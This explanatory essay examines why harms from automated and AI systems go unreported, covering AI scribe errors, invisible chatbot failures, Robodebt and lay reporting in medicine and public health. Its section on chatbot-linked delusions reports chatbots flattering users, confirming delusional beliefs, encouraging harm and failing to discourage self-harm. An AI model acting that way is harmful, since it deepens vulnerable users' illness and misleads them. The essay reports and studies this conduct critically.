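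Reporters are more likely to hear about a nurse who was right to resist an alert than about one who was wrong, and ignoring a correct alert can delay treatment. AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes a study of another sepsis system, TREWS. Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when staff dismissed it, confirmed it later or never responded. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but staff may still have been quicker to confirm the obvious cases.

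False alarms also take up nurses' time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser hospital, estimated that about half the alerts from its central monitoring team were false. Although that rate might be acceptable for a deadly condition, hospital policy required staff to evaluate every alert, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk.

### Errors that workers miss

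People who work with a computer tend to accept its output too readily, which researchers call *automation bias*. Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre for human factors in health care, described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts, one of which contained an error. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes him as saying that 75% of the physicians missed the error. He blamed human nature more than the physicians, since people are generally poor at staying constantly vigilant.

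If the doctors in the hospital system had missed errors in their scribe's notes at that rate, they would have noticed about 3,900 of the estimated 15,700 faulty notes and commented on one in ten of those. Nearly 11,800 would have gone into patients' records uncorrected. The real number could be much lower, since a doctor who has just had the conversation can spot a mistake more easily than one reading a draft reply. But the example shows why it matters whether doctors who don't comment are correcting errors or missing them.

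British regulation relies on clinicians to check what AI scribes write. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, because the clinician checks the summary. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that none of the 27 scribes in use is regulated as a medical device. Participants at a workshop held by the British regulator warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. If so, a larger share of a scribe's errors could go uncorrected as it improves, even if it makes fewer of them.

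Some errors are also harder to see than others. An invented date looks like careful record-keeping, and an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. Automatic checking does not yet solve the problem of omissions. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues describe, AI models that checked notes against transcripts were good at detecting added or altered content, but they usually did little better than chance at detecting missing content.

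Workers may also notice that an AI's output differs from their own observations and trust the AI instead. *Making Visible, Making Invisible* followed four South Korean social workers who tried an AI scribe for two weeks while caring for older people at home. The scribe picked up things they had missed in interviews, and they found and corrected its errors. But they also began to check their own observations against the recording and the AI's citations, which they came to treat as somewhat authoritative. A recording is more reliable than memory for what a client said, but it can't show that the client looked thinner than last month.

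Other errors, like the racial bias in the health-cost algorithm, are invisible in any single record. Parker's example is a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which a social worker would find harder to spot than a false statement.

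## Why does harm that people notice go unreported or ignored?

Most of the doctors who used an AI scribe sent no comments, so the hospital system learned of only a small fraction of the scribe's mistakes. Several things can prevent a harm from leading to a change in the system. The person affected may not recognise it as a harm or know that a system was involved. They may have nowhere to report it, or fear the consequences of reporting it. If they do report it, the people in charge may not believe them, or may believe them but change nothing.

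Moderate losses at each of these six points add up to a large one. If 70% of the harms that reached each point got past it, only about 12% would lead to any action. Removing one of the six points would raise that to about 17%. A new complaints form will therefore achieve little if claimants don't know that software decided their case, or if nobody acts on the complaints.

### Failures without complaints

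Chatbot users can complain just by typing, but they rarely do. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a collection from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for having their conversations published without their names. They judged that 63% of the conversations had failed in some way. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12%, the user reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot or expressing frustration. In the other 9%, the user reacted to some problems and missed others.

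Potts and Sudhof read samples to work out the categories, but used AI models to judge the conversations in two stages. First, three models tagged each conversation with any of 63 signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user. Then one of the three, Claude Opus 4.6, used a summary of the tags, without the conversation, to judge whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. GPT-5.4 did the same for a sample of 10,000 conversations, and the two models agreed on 94% of them. They agreed on 86% when they judged from the conversations alone.

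The 94% figure makes the method look more reliable than it is. Both models read the same summaries, so a mistake in the tags would mislead both. They agreed much less on the tags. For factual errors, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Nobody asked the users whether they got what they wanted.

Users may notice a problem without giving any sign of it. The most common pattern among the invisible failures was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user stops without having got a proper answer. Some of those users probably recognised that the answer was bad. Also, 63% of the conversations contained only one message from the user, so there was no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The 79% therefore includes both people who missed the problem and people who saw it but didn't bother to say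 so, and an operator who relies on complaints will hear from neither group.

The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that means little here because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to object to them.

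Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Programmers can run the code and see whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot about history can't test the answer that way and may leave satisfied with a wrong one.

### Why trained people don't report

Doctors have had official schemes for reporting drug side effects for decades, but they mostly don't use them. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of side effects went unreported. The median was 94%, and still 85% for specific serious side effects of specific drugs.

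The estimates also varied a lot, with the middle half falling between 82% and 98%. This makes it risky to estimate total cases from the number of reports. Sixty reports would imply 1,000 cases if 94% go unreported, but about 330 if 82% do and 3,000 if 98% do.

López-González and colleagues (2009) reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals don't report adverse drug reactions. The most common factor, found in 95% of the studies, was ignorance, such as believing that only severe reactions need reporting. Fear of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion was a factor in 72%. Two-thirds of the studies found doctors who thought the one case they had seen could add nothing to medical knowledge. That belief is reasonable for any one doctor, but if they all hold it, reports never accumulate.

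People harmed by AI systems usually have no dedicated scheme for reporting it. Dai and colleagues found no public mechanism for collecting reports about a particular AI system in mainstream use, so people post on social media instead. Posting worked for ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew about a week after users began sharing examples. But the flattery affected almost everyone and made for funny screenshots. A fault that affects few people, or that is dull or embarrassing to describe, is unlikely to spread this way.

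### Harm the user cannot see

For some users, the chatbot's agreement was much more dangerous. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept confirming these beliefs. He wrote to politicians about his discovery and was admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

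Someone in this state doesn't report harm because he believes he has made a discovery. He may even ask the chatbot whether he is right. Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his ideas were realistic, and it reinforced the delusion, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). Other users' beliefs were eventually tested by events. Micky Small went to a beach for a sunset date with a writer whom ChatGPT had invented, and nobody came, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

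Relatives were often the first to see that something was wrong. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* recounts how a Canadian named Etienne Brisson started collecting stories from people on Reddit in March 2025, while his uncle was in hospital. This effort became the Human Line Project, a support group. By January 2026 it had around 200 members, including friends and relatives of users, according to an NPR story carried by WAER (2026). By early May it had gathered 414 cases from 31 countries, according to a BBC report relayed by Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*.

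In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that people had sent to the group between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Clinicians read each report and found that 102 described delusions.

| What the report described | Users' own reports | Other people's reports |
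|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight (not recognising one's own illness) | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 19% | 48% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21% | 4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Relatives mentioned the changes they could see from outside, while users were far more likely to mention what the chatbot had told them and how hard it was to stop using it. An investigator who heard from only one group would get a one-sided account. But the two groups described different cases and filled in different forms. The relatives' form, for example, asked directly whether the person had become isolated, which may explain part of the difference between their accounts. Relatives may also write mainly about the worst cases, as four of their reports described a suicide.

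People can miss harm to someone they are close to. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts.

Other families notice the decline but miss its cause. *AI Psychosis* (2026), an Observer investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes Jim, a sign-maker in the west of England who became convinced in spring 2025 that the chatbot Grok was alive. His partner thought he seemed drunk. His family took him to several hospitals, which sent him home. The family encouraged him to spend time on his laptop because nothing else kept him still. When he was detained, his doctors let him keep his devices, and he went on talking to Grok from the ward. Nobody connected the chatbot with his illness for months.

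### What the cases can support

The 414 cases show that the problem exists in many countries, but not how common it is or how often the chatbot was the cause. People chose to come forward, and nobody has confirmed the diagnoses. The clinicians who read the 185 reports initially agreed on only 71% of them about whether delusions were present. The Human Line Project also works with lawyers who are suing AI companies, so it has an interest in finding cases. Brisson is a co-author of the study by Morrin and colleagues, though he did not code the reports. Two other authors have had OpenAI funding for separate research.

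The only large estimate comes from OpenAI, which announced in October 2025 that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Michigan Public (2026) reports that NPR could not verify the figure, and a member of OpenAI's wellbeing council told the Observer that the council didn't know how the company had arrived at it. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure harm done by ChatGPT, because it doesn't show whether these users were already ill or became ill while using the chatbot. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. At that rate, about 2.7 million of the 800 million users would have it, before counting other illnesses that can cause psychosis.

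The support group's cases have been more useful for learning what goes wrong in the conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who said a chatbot had harmed them. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project. An AI model labeled more than 80% of the chatbots' messages as showing signs of flattery or excessive agreement.

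Several of the same researchers then replayed parts of the logs to newer models and compared the replies with the originals (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026, *DelusionEval*). The rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, was 86.2% in the original conversations and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded. But the researchers had picked the worst stretches of each log, and when they replayed those stretches to GPT-4o, the model behind most of the originals, its rate was only 50.3%. About half of the apparent improvement therefore came from selecting the worst stretches. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure, and it is still large.

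The test also confirmed that long conversations are riskier. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tests its chatbot with single questions would miss this, but the users in the support group had typically been talking to theirs for months.

### Robodebt

Thousands of people recognised a harm, traced it to Australia's Robodebt scheme and reported it, but the government kept the scheme running for about three years. The government used the scheme to identify people it claimed had been overpaid benefits. The scheme relied on simple automation, not machine learning, and its central calculation was a division. In 2023, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

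Benefit recipients had to declare their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office usually held only a yearly total from each employer. From 2015 the government compared the two and asked people to explain any difference. If they couldn't produce payslips, often for jobs they had left years before, the government spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings.

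Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all. She then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year, correctly declaring no earnings. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (the real rules were more complicated), it calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but people with irregular work are the most likely to move on and off benefits.

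Officials had plenty of warning. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers doubted that such debts would be lawful. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who dealt with the cases, wrote to the head of her department explaining how the scheme was producing false debts. By then, recipients and their supporters had started NotMyDebt, an online campaign that published people's accounts and helped them challenge their bills. Anyone who read dozens of these accounts could see that the calculation was at fault.

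Complaining in public carried a risk. The Royal Commission found that the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, had used information about recipients in the media to distract from and discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power. Few people will describe their debts to a newspaper if they expect the government to answer with their personal details. (Legal protection for people who report can reduce this fear.)

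Private complaints often worked, but only for the person who complained. Officials would reduce or cancel a debt when someone found their payslips, but they kept averaging other people's incomes. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. Rulings at that level were not public, so his decision helped that claimant but did not change the scheme. Meanwhile, the government was relying on the scheme for savings, which included false debts that people had paid.

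It took legal action to stop the scheme, because the government could ignore a campaign but a judge could order it to stop. When Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, the department wiped her debt before a judge could rule on the method. Deanna Amato brought a second case that year. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's senior lawyers, advised that averaging could not support the debts, and in November the government stopped relying on it alone and conceded Amato's case. In 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. The NotMyDebt campaign kept the scheme in the news, but it is hard to say how much that hastened its end.

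### Prejudice, or missing words?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), gives two accounts of why people who know something go unheard. In *testimonial injustice*, a listener gives someone's word too little weight because of prejudice about the kind of person they are, rather than because of an honest mistake about whether they are reliable. Her main example is the jury in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black.

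People suffer *hermeneutical injustice* when they cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. The concept is missing partly because people like them have had little say in forming the society's concepts. Fricker describes Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could give only "personal reasons" for leaving, and officials refused her claim. The term "sexual harassment" came from a group of women, including Wood, who met to compare such experiences.

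Robodebt's victims could describe the problem, and many said that they had declared their income correctly. Prejudice against people on benefits probably made it easier to treat them as debtors until they proved otherwise. But the department also disregarded its own staff, government lawyers and a law professor, none of whom were suspected of cheating the benefits system. Testimonial injustice may explain why officials doubted the recipients at first, but the savings better explain why the scheme continued after experts had said the same thing.

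Jim's case looks more like Wood's. He suspected that Grok was making him ill, but he told the Observer that when he tried to explain this, his family and doctors seemed to hear "something completely different". Months later he read a news article about Brisson's support group and learned of hundreds of others. He raised this with his mental health worker, who agreed that his experience fitted the pattern.

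By Fricker's definition, though, Jim was probably unlucky rather than wronged. She says that someone whose medical condition doctors do not yet understand has had bad luck, unless the person's exclusion helped cause the gap in understanding. In spring 2025 this kind of illness was new to psychiatrists too. The psychosis may also have made Jim hard to follow. It was not prejudice to doubt a man who saw lines of code in front of his eyes, although he turned out to be right about the chatbot. The case for injustice would be stronger today if a doctor who had read about such delusions dismissed a patient's suspicion merely because the patient had a psychiatric history.

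The right remedy depends on this distinction. A support group can supply a missing concept by bringing scattered people together. NotMyDebt did this in Australia, but people kept receiving bills.

### How AIDS activists got a hearing

People with AIDS in the United States faced a fatal disease and considerable prejudice, but within a few years some of them were helping to design drug trials. The sociologist Steven Epstein (1995) explains how in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*.

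In the mid-1980s, researchers tested the drug AZT by giving it to some patients and giving others a placebo, an inactive capsule. Some patients had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were getting the drug, and some who had it shared it with others who didn't. Patients also took other medicines that the rules forbade. The patients knew about these practices, but they did not appear in the trial data.

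Patients assigned to a placebo could spoil a trial by secretly taking the drug. Suppose 20% of patients would die on the placebo and 10% on the drug. If half of the placebo group secretly takes full doses of the drug, the group's death rate falls to 15%, and the measured benefit shrinks from ten percentage points to five. Researchers would need roughly four times as many patients to detect it. The activists' argument that desperate people would not obey rules they thought cruel was therefore statistical as well as moral.

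Epstein describes several reasons why researchers began to listen to activists. Activists learned the science. Mark Harrington, a member of the New York protest group ACT UP who had no scientific training, started by listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a glossary for other members. Activists could also claim to speak for patients, and researchers needed patients to enrol and follow the trial rules. Activists also took a side in an existing dispute among scientists. Some researchers wanted tidy trials with very similar patients, while others preferred to test drugs on the mixed population that would take them. Activists backed the second group and received scientific support in return.

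By the early 1990s, activists sat on the committees of the federal AIDS trials network. Researchers admitted a wider range of patients to trials and relaxed the bans on taking other medicines. Robodebt's victims had no comparable leverage over the government, which could take the money from their tax refunds without their cooperation.

Success separated the leading activists from the people they spoke for. Most of those who mastered the science were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and women and people of colour in the movement objected that their own concerns came second. Learning virology took time, which also divided activists who could follow a discussion of trial design from those who could not. As the experts spent more time with researchers, they came to accept more of the researchers' standards, and other activists began to distrust them. In 1992 several leading figures, including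 Harrington, left ACT UP's New York chapter to form the Treatment Action Group. Researchers could still consult patients' representatives, but those representatives now read the same journals as the researchers.

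## How accurate are reports from patients, volunteers and communities?

Officials sometimes have good reason to ignore a complaint, because many complaints are mistaken. Few researchers have checked how often people's reports about AI systems are right, but medicine, public health and conservation have relied on similar reports for decades. Researchers in those fields have compared thousands of them with laboratory tests, cancer registries and experts' measurements. The results vary widely. In tropical forests, villagers' records closely matched scientists', while in an Ebola epidemic only about one alert in 760 led to a confirmed case.

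### Patients who report side effects

Britain's Yellow Card scheme has accepted reports of suspected side effects of medicines from health professionals since 1964 and from patients since October 2005. Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, compared the 5,180 reports patients sent over the next two years with 20,949 from professionals.

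Patients' reports were about as likely as professionals' to describe reactions that the medicines regulator classes as serious (58.3% against 58.8%), but less likely to describe reactions that put someone in hospital (12.9% against 18.8%). Patients wrote about three times as much. They typically took 104 days to report, against 28 for professionals, although most patients' reports lacked the dates needed to calculate the delay.

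A pharmacist and a biomedical scientist judged whether the drugs had caused the reactions described in a sample of the reports, and a doctor settled their disagreements. The table shows their verdicts on 11 combinations of drug and reaction that stood out statistically in the patients' reports and that professionals had also reported.

| Was the drug the cause? | Patients' reports (56) | Professionals' reports (43) |
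|---|---|---|
| Probably | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Possibly | 55.4% | 58.1% |
| Unlikely | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Incomplete or conflicting information | 26.8% | 18.6% |

The two groups did about equally well, and in samples this small the differences could easily be due to chance. But "possibly" is a weak standard, meaning only that the timing fits and that another illness or medicine could also explain the reaction. Very few reports from either group could establish a cause on their own.

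Avery and colleagues also checked whether the combinations that stood out were already in the drugs' official product information, which lists side effects that experts accept. Of the 300 they checked from each group, 79% of those from patients and 71% of those from professionals were listed, either exactly or as a similar reaction. However, patients may blame a drug for a symptom after reading about it in the leaflet, which weakens this match as evidence that their reports are accurate.

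Reactions not yet listed in the product information are a harder test. That information later included 11 of the 59 that patients reported (19%) and 33 of the 75 that professionals reported (44%). The professionals did much better, but they also reported more often on new drugs, whose product information was probably still changing.

Patients' reports were most useful when added to professionals' reports, because the two groups reported different things. Only 10.6% of the combinations of drug and reaction came from both. When the researchers combined the two sets of reports, they gained 47 statistical signals of serious reactions missing from the product information and lost eight that had appeared in the professionals' reports alone. Not all of the 47 were discoveries. For example, diazepam came up as a suspected cause of muscle spasms, which doctors prescribe it to treat. Those patients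 may well have had spasms while taking diazepam, but that does not mean the drug caused them.

Newer data suggest that patients also fill in the forms about as completely as professionals do. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) examined Yellow Card reports about diabetes medicines. Patients' reports contained 80% of the basic details, compared with 82% for professionals' reports and 69% for those that came through drug companies. A complete report can still be wrong, but it gives investigators details they can check.

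Nobody can calculate the scheme's sensitivity from these reports, since most side effects go unreported.

### Ebola alerts in Sierra Leone

Ebola surveillance allows a better calculation because a laboratory test can confirm whether a patient has the disease. In 2015, aid organisations and Sierra Leone's health ministry set up a network of 7,416 village monitors, who were volunteers or existing community health workers. The monitors telephoned a supervisor when they learned of possible signs of Ebola, such as two sick people in one household or an unsafe burial. The supervisor made initial enquiries and passed on any reports that still seemed suspicious.

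Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015*, traced 12,126 alerts from community monitors in nine districts between February and September 2015. Only 287 concerned people who met the official definition of a suspected, probable or confirmed case, and 16 of those people had Ebola. The health ministry knew of 53 confirmed cases in the same districts, so the monitors detected 30% of the known cases. Their share of all cases may be lower, because the 53 don't include any that everyone missed.

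The researchers report a positive predictive value of 6% (16 of 287), or 0.13% when calculated over all the alerts.

The monitors probably made few mistakes about what had happened, even though 99.87% of their alerts turned out not to be Ebola. They had learned six specific warning signs, but they put 95% of their alerts under "other". Most of these reported only that someone in the village had died, which was presumably true in nearly every case. The monitors left it to others to find out whether Ebola was the cause.

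The disease was also very rare by then in the nine districts, which had more than 3.5 million people. *Community Event-Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease in Sierra Leone* explains that delays kept the network from reaching full scale until June 2015, after the epidemic had peaked. With so few cases, even excellent monitors would have raised mostly false alarms.

*Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease* gives a sensitivity of 84.6% and a positive predictive value of 49.4% for the system in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had a large epidemic from 2018 to 2020. These figures measure how well the decision to validate an alert agreed with the definition of a suspected case, so they can make the system look far better than Sierra Leone's. Most people who meet such a definition may not have Ebola, and in Sierra Leone 94% of them tested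 negative. A fairer comparison is the share of all alerts that met the definition, which was 9.2% in the Congo and 2.4% in Sierra Leone.

Sierra Leone's monitors were most valuable for the cases that other methods were likely to miss. Health workers normally found new patients by watching the contacts of earlier ones. During six weeks in Kambia district, six of the 13 confirmed patients were not on any contact list. The monitors found four of the six, within one to three days of the first symptoms. The other two were found after five and seven days. Six patients are too few to prove much, but each could have started an undetected outbreak. The monitors also found three measles outbreaks, which they had not been asked to look for.

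The network cost about $1.3 million to set up and $129,000 a month to run. Over seven months that comes to about $2.2 million, or nearly $140,000 for each confirmed case. Negative tests on people who had died were also useful, because they helped to show that a district was free of Ebola.

The monitors' worst failing was that they reported few sick people. The aim was to find patients while they were alive, but only 14% of alerts concerned illness. Ratnayake and colleagues think monitors probably feared their neighbours' reaction, especially if the patient turned out not to have Ebola.

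### Villagers and scientists in the same forest

Conservation researchers have compared local people with scientists more directly, by having both measure the same thing. Danielsen, Enghoff and colleagues (2021) review five of their own tests in *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring*. In one, community members and scientists each patrolled forests in Madagascar, Nicaragua, the Philippines and Tanzania. They recorded 68 forest resources and uses every three months for two and a half years, which gave 300 pairs of records. In another, both groups measured the amount of wood in 289 plots in Indonesia, China, Laos and Vietnam. A third test, in Nicaragua, compared what villagers said in group discussions about the abundance of plants, birds and mammals with counts made on walks through the forest.

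In all five tests, the two groups' results were very similar. Danielsen and colleagues do not find this surprising, because people who are trained, have a simple task or know the species well have no obvious reason to count less accurately than scientists.

Comparing community members' reports with scientists' findings shows whether the two groups agree, but not whether they are accurate, because both could make the same mistake. When they disagree, the scientists may be wrong. In Australia, Indigenous community members and scientists surveyed the same population of lizards, and the community members found shyer animals that the scientists tended to miss. A study that treated the scientists' list as the truth would have counted those extra finds as errors.

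The team that ran these tests has spent 20 years developing local monitoring, so independent replication would be useful. People may also count differently when they have a stake in the result. *Towards a more balanced view of the potentials of locally-based monitoring* warns that villagers and governments often struggle over who controls a forest, and use information against each other. A village paid to protect its trees, for example, has a reason to report that they are thriving. Officials can have similar motives, as Flint's lead test showed.

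### Air samples in a plastic bucket

In the late 1990s, residents of the Diamond neighbourhood in Norco, Louisiana, some of whom lived fifty feet from a Shell chemical plant, began testing their own air. *Buckets of Resistance* (Ottinger, 2010) describes their method. A resident spent a few minutes drawing air into a plastic bag inside a five-gallon bucket with a small vacuum pump, then sent the bag to a laboratory. The group that trained residents told them to sample when the smell was at least seven on a scale of one to ten.

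Bucket sampling has detected real pollution. In 1998 one sample contained high levels of methyl ethyl ketone, a solvent, and other chemicals. Environmental agencies confirmed the result with their own tests and traced the chemicals to a leak at the Shell plant. In Mossville, also in Louisiana, bucket results helped persuade federal officials to investigate high levels of benzene, which they traced to a pile of contaminated rags. Nobody has published a count of the samples that didn't lead to a confirmed problem, so the method's positive predictive value can't be calculated from these successes.

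Regulators were unsure how far to trust the buckets. Louisiana's head of toxic air monitoring said the bags were often contaminated. When residents near Houston took bucket samples alongside the regulators' steel canisters in 2002 and 2003, only some of the results matched. However, regulators did not question the laboratory analysis, because the residents' laboratory used the same federal method as their own. According to activists, regulators almost never acted on a complaint about a smell alone, but a measurement made with a recognised method could prompt an inspection.

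Residents failed when they argued that the air was unhealthy. Louisiana's limits for toxic chemicals applied to averages over eight hours or a year, but a bucket sample covered only a few minutes. In 2000, residents of nearby New Sarpy announced finding benzene at three and a half times the state limit. Regulators called such comparisons invalid, and they were right about the arithmetic. If benzene stayed at 3.5 times a limit for five minutes and then vanished, the average over eight hours would be less than 4% of that limit.

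But the regulators' method, which was to collect air for 24 hours every sixth day, was almost certain to miss what the residents were smelling. If a plant released enough benzene to raise the level to 100 times normal for an hour, there would be a five-in-six chance that no sample was taken that day. Even if one was, the 24-hour average would be only about five times normal, and the year's average would barely change.

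The two sides disagreed about whether short bursts of pollution cause long-term harm to health. Neither the buckets nor the canisters could settle that, since both measured chemicals, not illness. Ottinger, who had volunteered for the residents' support group, argues that the rules decided the matter in advance by recognising only averages. Shell and a neighbouring refinery later paid for monitoring that followed the state's method, and declared that Norco's air met the standard. Residents could not have afforded this monitoring, and using it would have meant accepting that only averages matter. Ottinger suggests using instruments that measure continuously, which would record both peaks and averages.

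### Woburn and the other clusters

In the 1970s, parents in Woburn, Massachusetts, noticed that several local children had leukaemia, and they suspected the water. Two of the town's wells turned out to be contaminated with industrial chemicals. The sociologist Phil Brown coined the term *popular epidemiology* for investigations like theirs, in which lay people gather evidence about a disease and enlist scientists to help.

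*Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviews later research on the parents' suspicions. The parents were right about the leukaemia, which was clearly more common than expected among Woburn's boys, though not among its girls. The evidence linking it to the water is weaker. The first official study found no significant difference in exposure between children with and without leukaemia. A 2002 reanalysis found that the risk rose with the amount of water from the two wells that the mother could have received during pregnancy, but not with the child's own exposure after birth.

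That reanalysis estimated that exposure in pregnancy multiplied the odds of leukaemia by 8.3, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 95. The researchers also looked at four periods of exposure, so the probability of getting at least one significant result by chance was up to 20%. The water is a plausible but unproven cause of the leukaemia.

Woburn, the subject of the best-selling book *A Civil Action*, was unusual among suspected cancer clusters. Goodman and colleagues collected 428 investigations that American health agencies carried out from 1990 to 2011 because people thought their community had too much cancer. These covered 567 suspected excesses, since some communities were worried about several kinds of cancer. Investigators confirmed 72 of the excesses, or 13%. They linked three of those to a suspected cause, and the cause was clear in only one.

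That one was in the area around Charleston, South Carolina, where the rate of cancer of the lining of the lung was four times what was expected. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard, where they would have been exposed to asbestos, which was already known to cause this cancer. The third link, after Charleston and Woburn, was in Toms River, New Jersey, where investigators connected pollution with leukaemia in girls but not in boys.

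The 13% is only a rough guide to how often communities are right. It is too high because it leaves out most of the alarms. Health agencies receive perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 enquiries about clusters each year and settle most of them by telephone. Some of the confirmed excesses are also due to chance. Even if none of the 567 suspected excesses had been real, a test with a 5% false positive rate would have confirmed about 28.

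In another way, the 13% understates the accuracy of these reports, because a real cluster in a small town can go unconfirmed for lack of cases. Suppose a town expects one case of a rare cancer in ten years, and pollution doubles the risk. The usual statistical test would require at least four cases, and the town would have only about a 14% chance of reaching that number.

### How chance produces a cluster

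Disease clusters that have a local cause look the same to residents as clusters that arise by chance. If the expected number of childhood leukaemia cases over ten years is one in each of 1,000 towns, and nothing in any town affects the risk, about 370 towns will have no cases, about 19 will have four or more, and three or four will have at least five. Parents in those last few towns would be correct to say that there is five times as much leukaemia as expected, even though the excess arose by chance.

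Now suppose one more town has a polluted well that makes leukaemia five times as likely, giving the town about a 56% chance of reaching five cases. On average, only about one in eight of the towns with five or more cases would then have a polluted well. Parents in all of them would have seen at least five sick children, and many could find a factory, a landfill or a power line nearby.

People can also create a cluster by choosing where to draw its edge. Suppose a town has eight childhood cases, exactly as many as expected, but five are in one neighbourhood with a quarter of the town's population. Only two cases would be expected there, so the neighbourhood has two and a half times the expected number. Epidemiologists compare this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a wall and then paints the target around the bullet hole. Statisticians can also create clusters this way. Goodman and colleagues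 cite an analysis of 85 cancers by county in Minnesota that produced 100,000 "clusters", of which 1,500 were statistically significant.

Five cases of leukaemia in one town are not convincing evidence once we allow for all the other places where a cluster could have appeared, whereas the caseworker's nine wrong decisions in 40 farm workers' cases are still convincing after a similar allowance.

### When are people likely to be right?

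People seem to be most accurate when they observe something directly, see it often, can point to a concrete event, and soon find out whether they were right. Villagers who patrol a forest every three months meet all these conditions. Patients taking a drug meet them to a lesser extent, since they feel the reaction themselves and can sometimes test their suspicion. In the Yellow Card study, 26% of the patthe patient reports that researchers read closely mentioned that the reaction improved when the patient stopped the drug, and 7% mentioned that it came back when the patient started again.

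Parents who suspect a cancer cluster meet almost none of the four conditions. They cannot see the exposure, they know of only a few cases, the disease may appear years after its cause, and they may never learn whether they were right. This comparison is informal because the fields differ in many other ways and nobody designed these studies to test the conditions. The Ebola monitors' reluctance to report sick neighbours suggests that people's reports also depend on what they stand to gain or lose.

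People are better at noticing a harm than at explaining it. In August 1994 a refinery in Rodeo, California, began to leak a toxic solution, and managers told workers to hose down the unit and keep it running. *Citizen Engineers at the Fenceline*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how people in neighbouring Crockett, who did not know about the leak, had sore throats, nausea and headaches that got worse over two weeks. A resident who blamed a virus would have been wrong about the cause, but a health department that collected such complaints could still have found that something was making the town ill.

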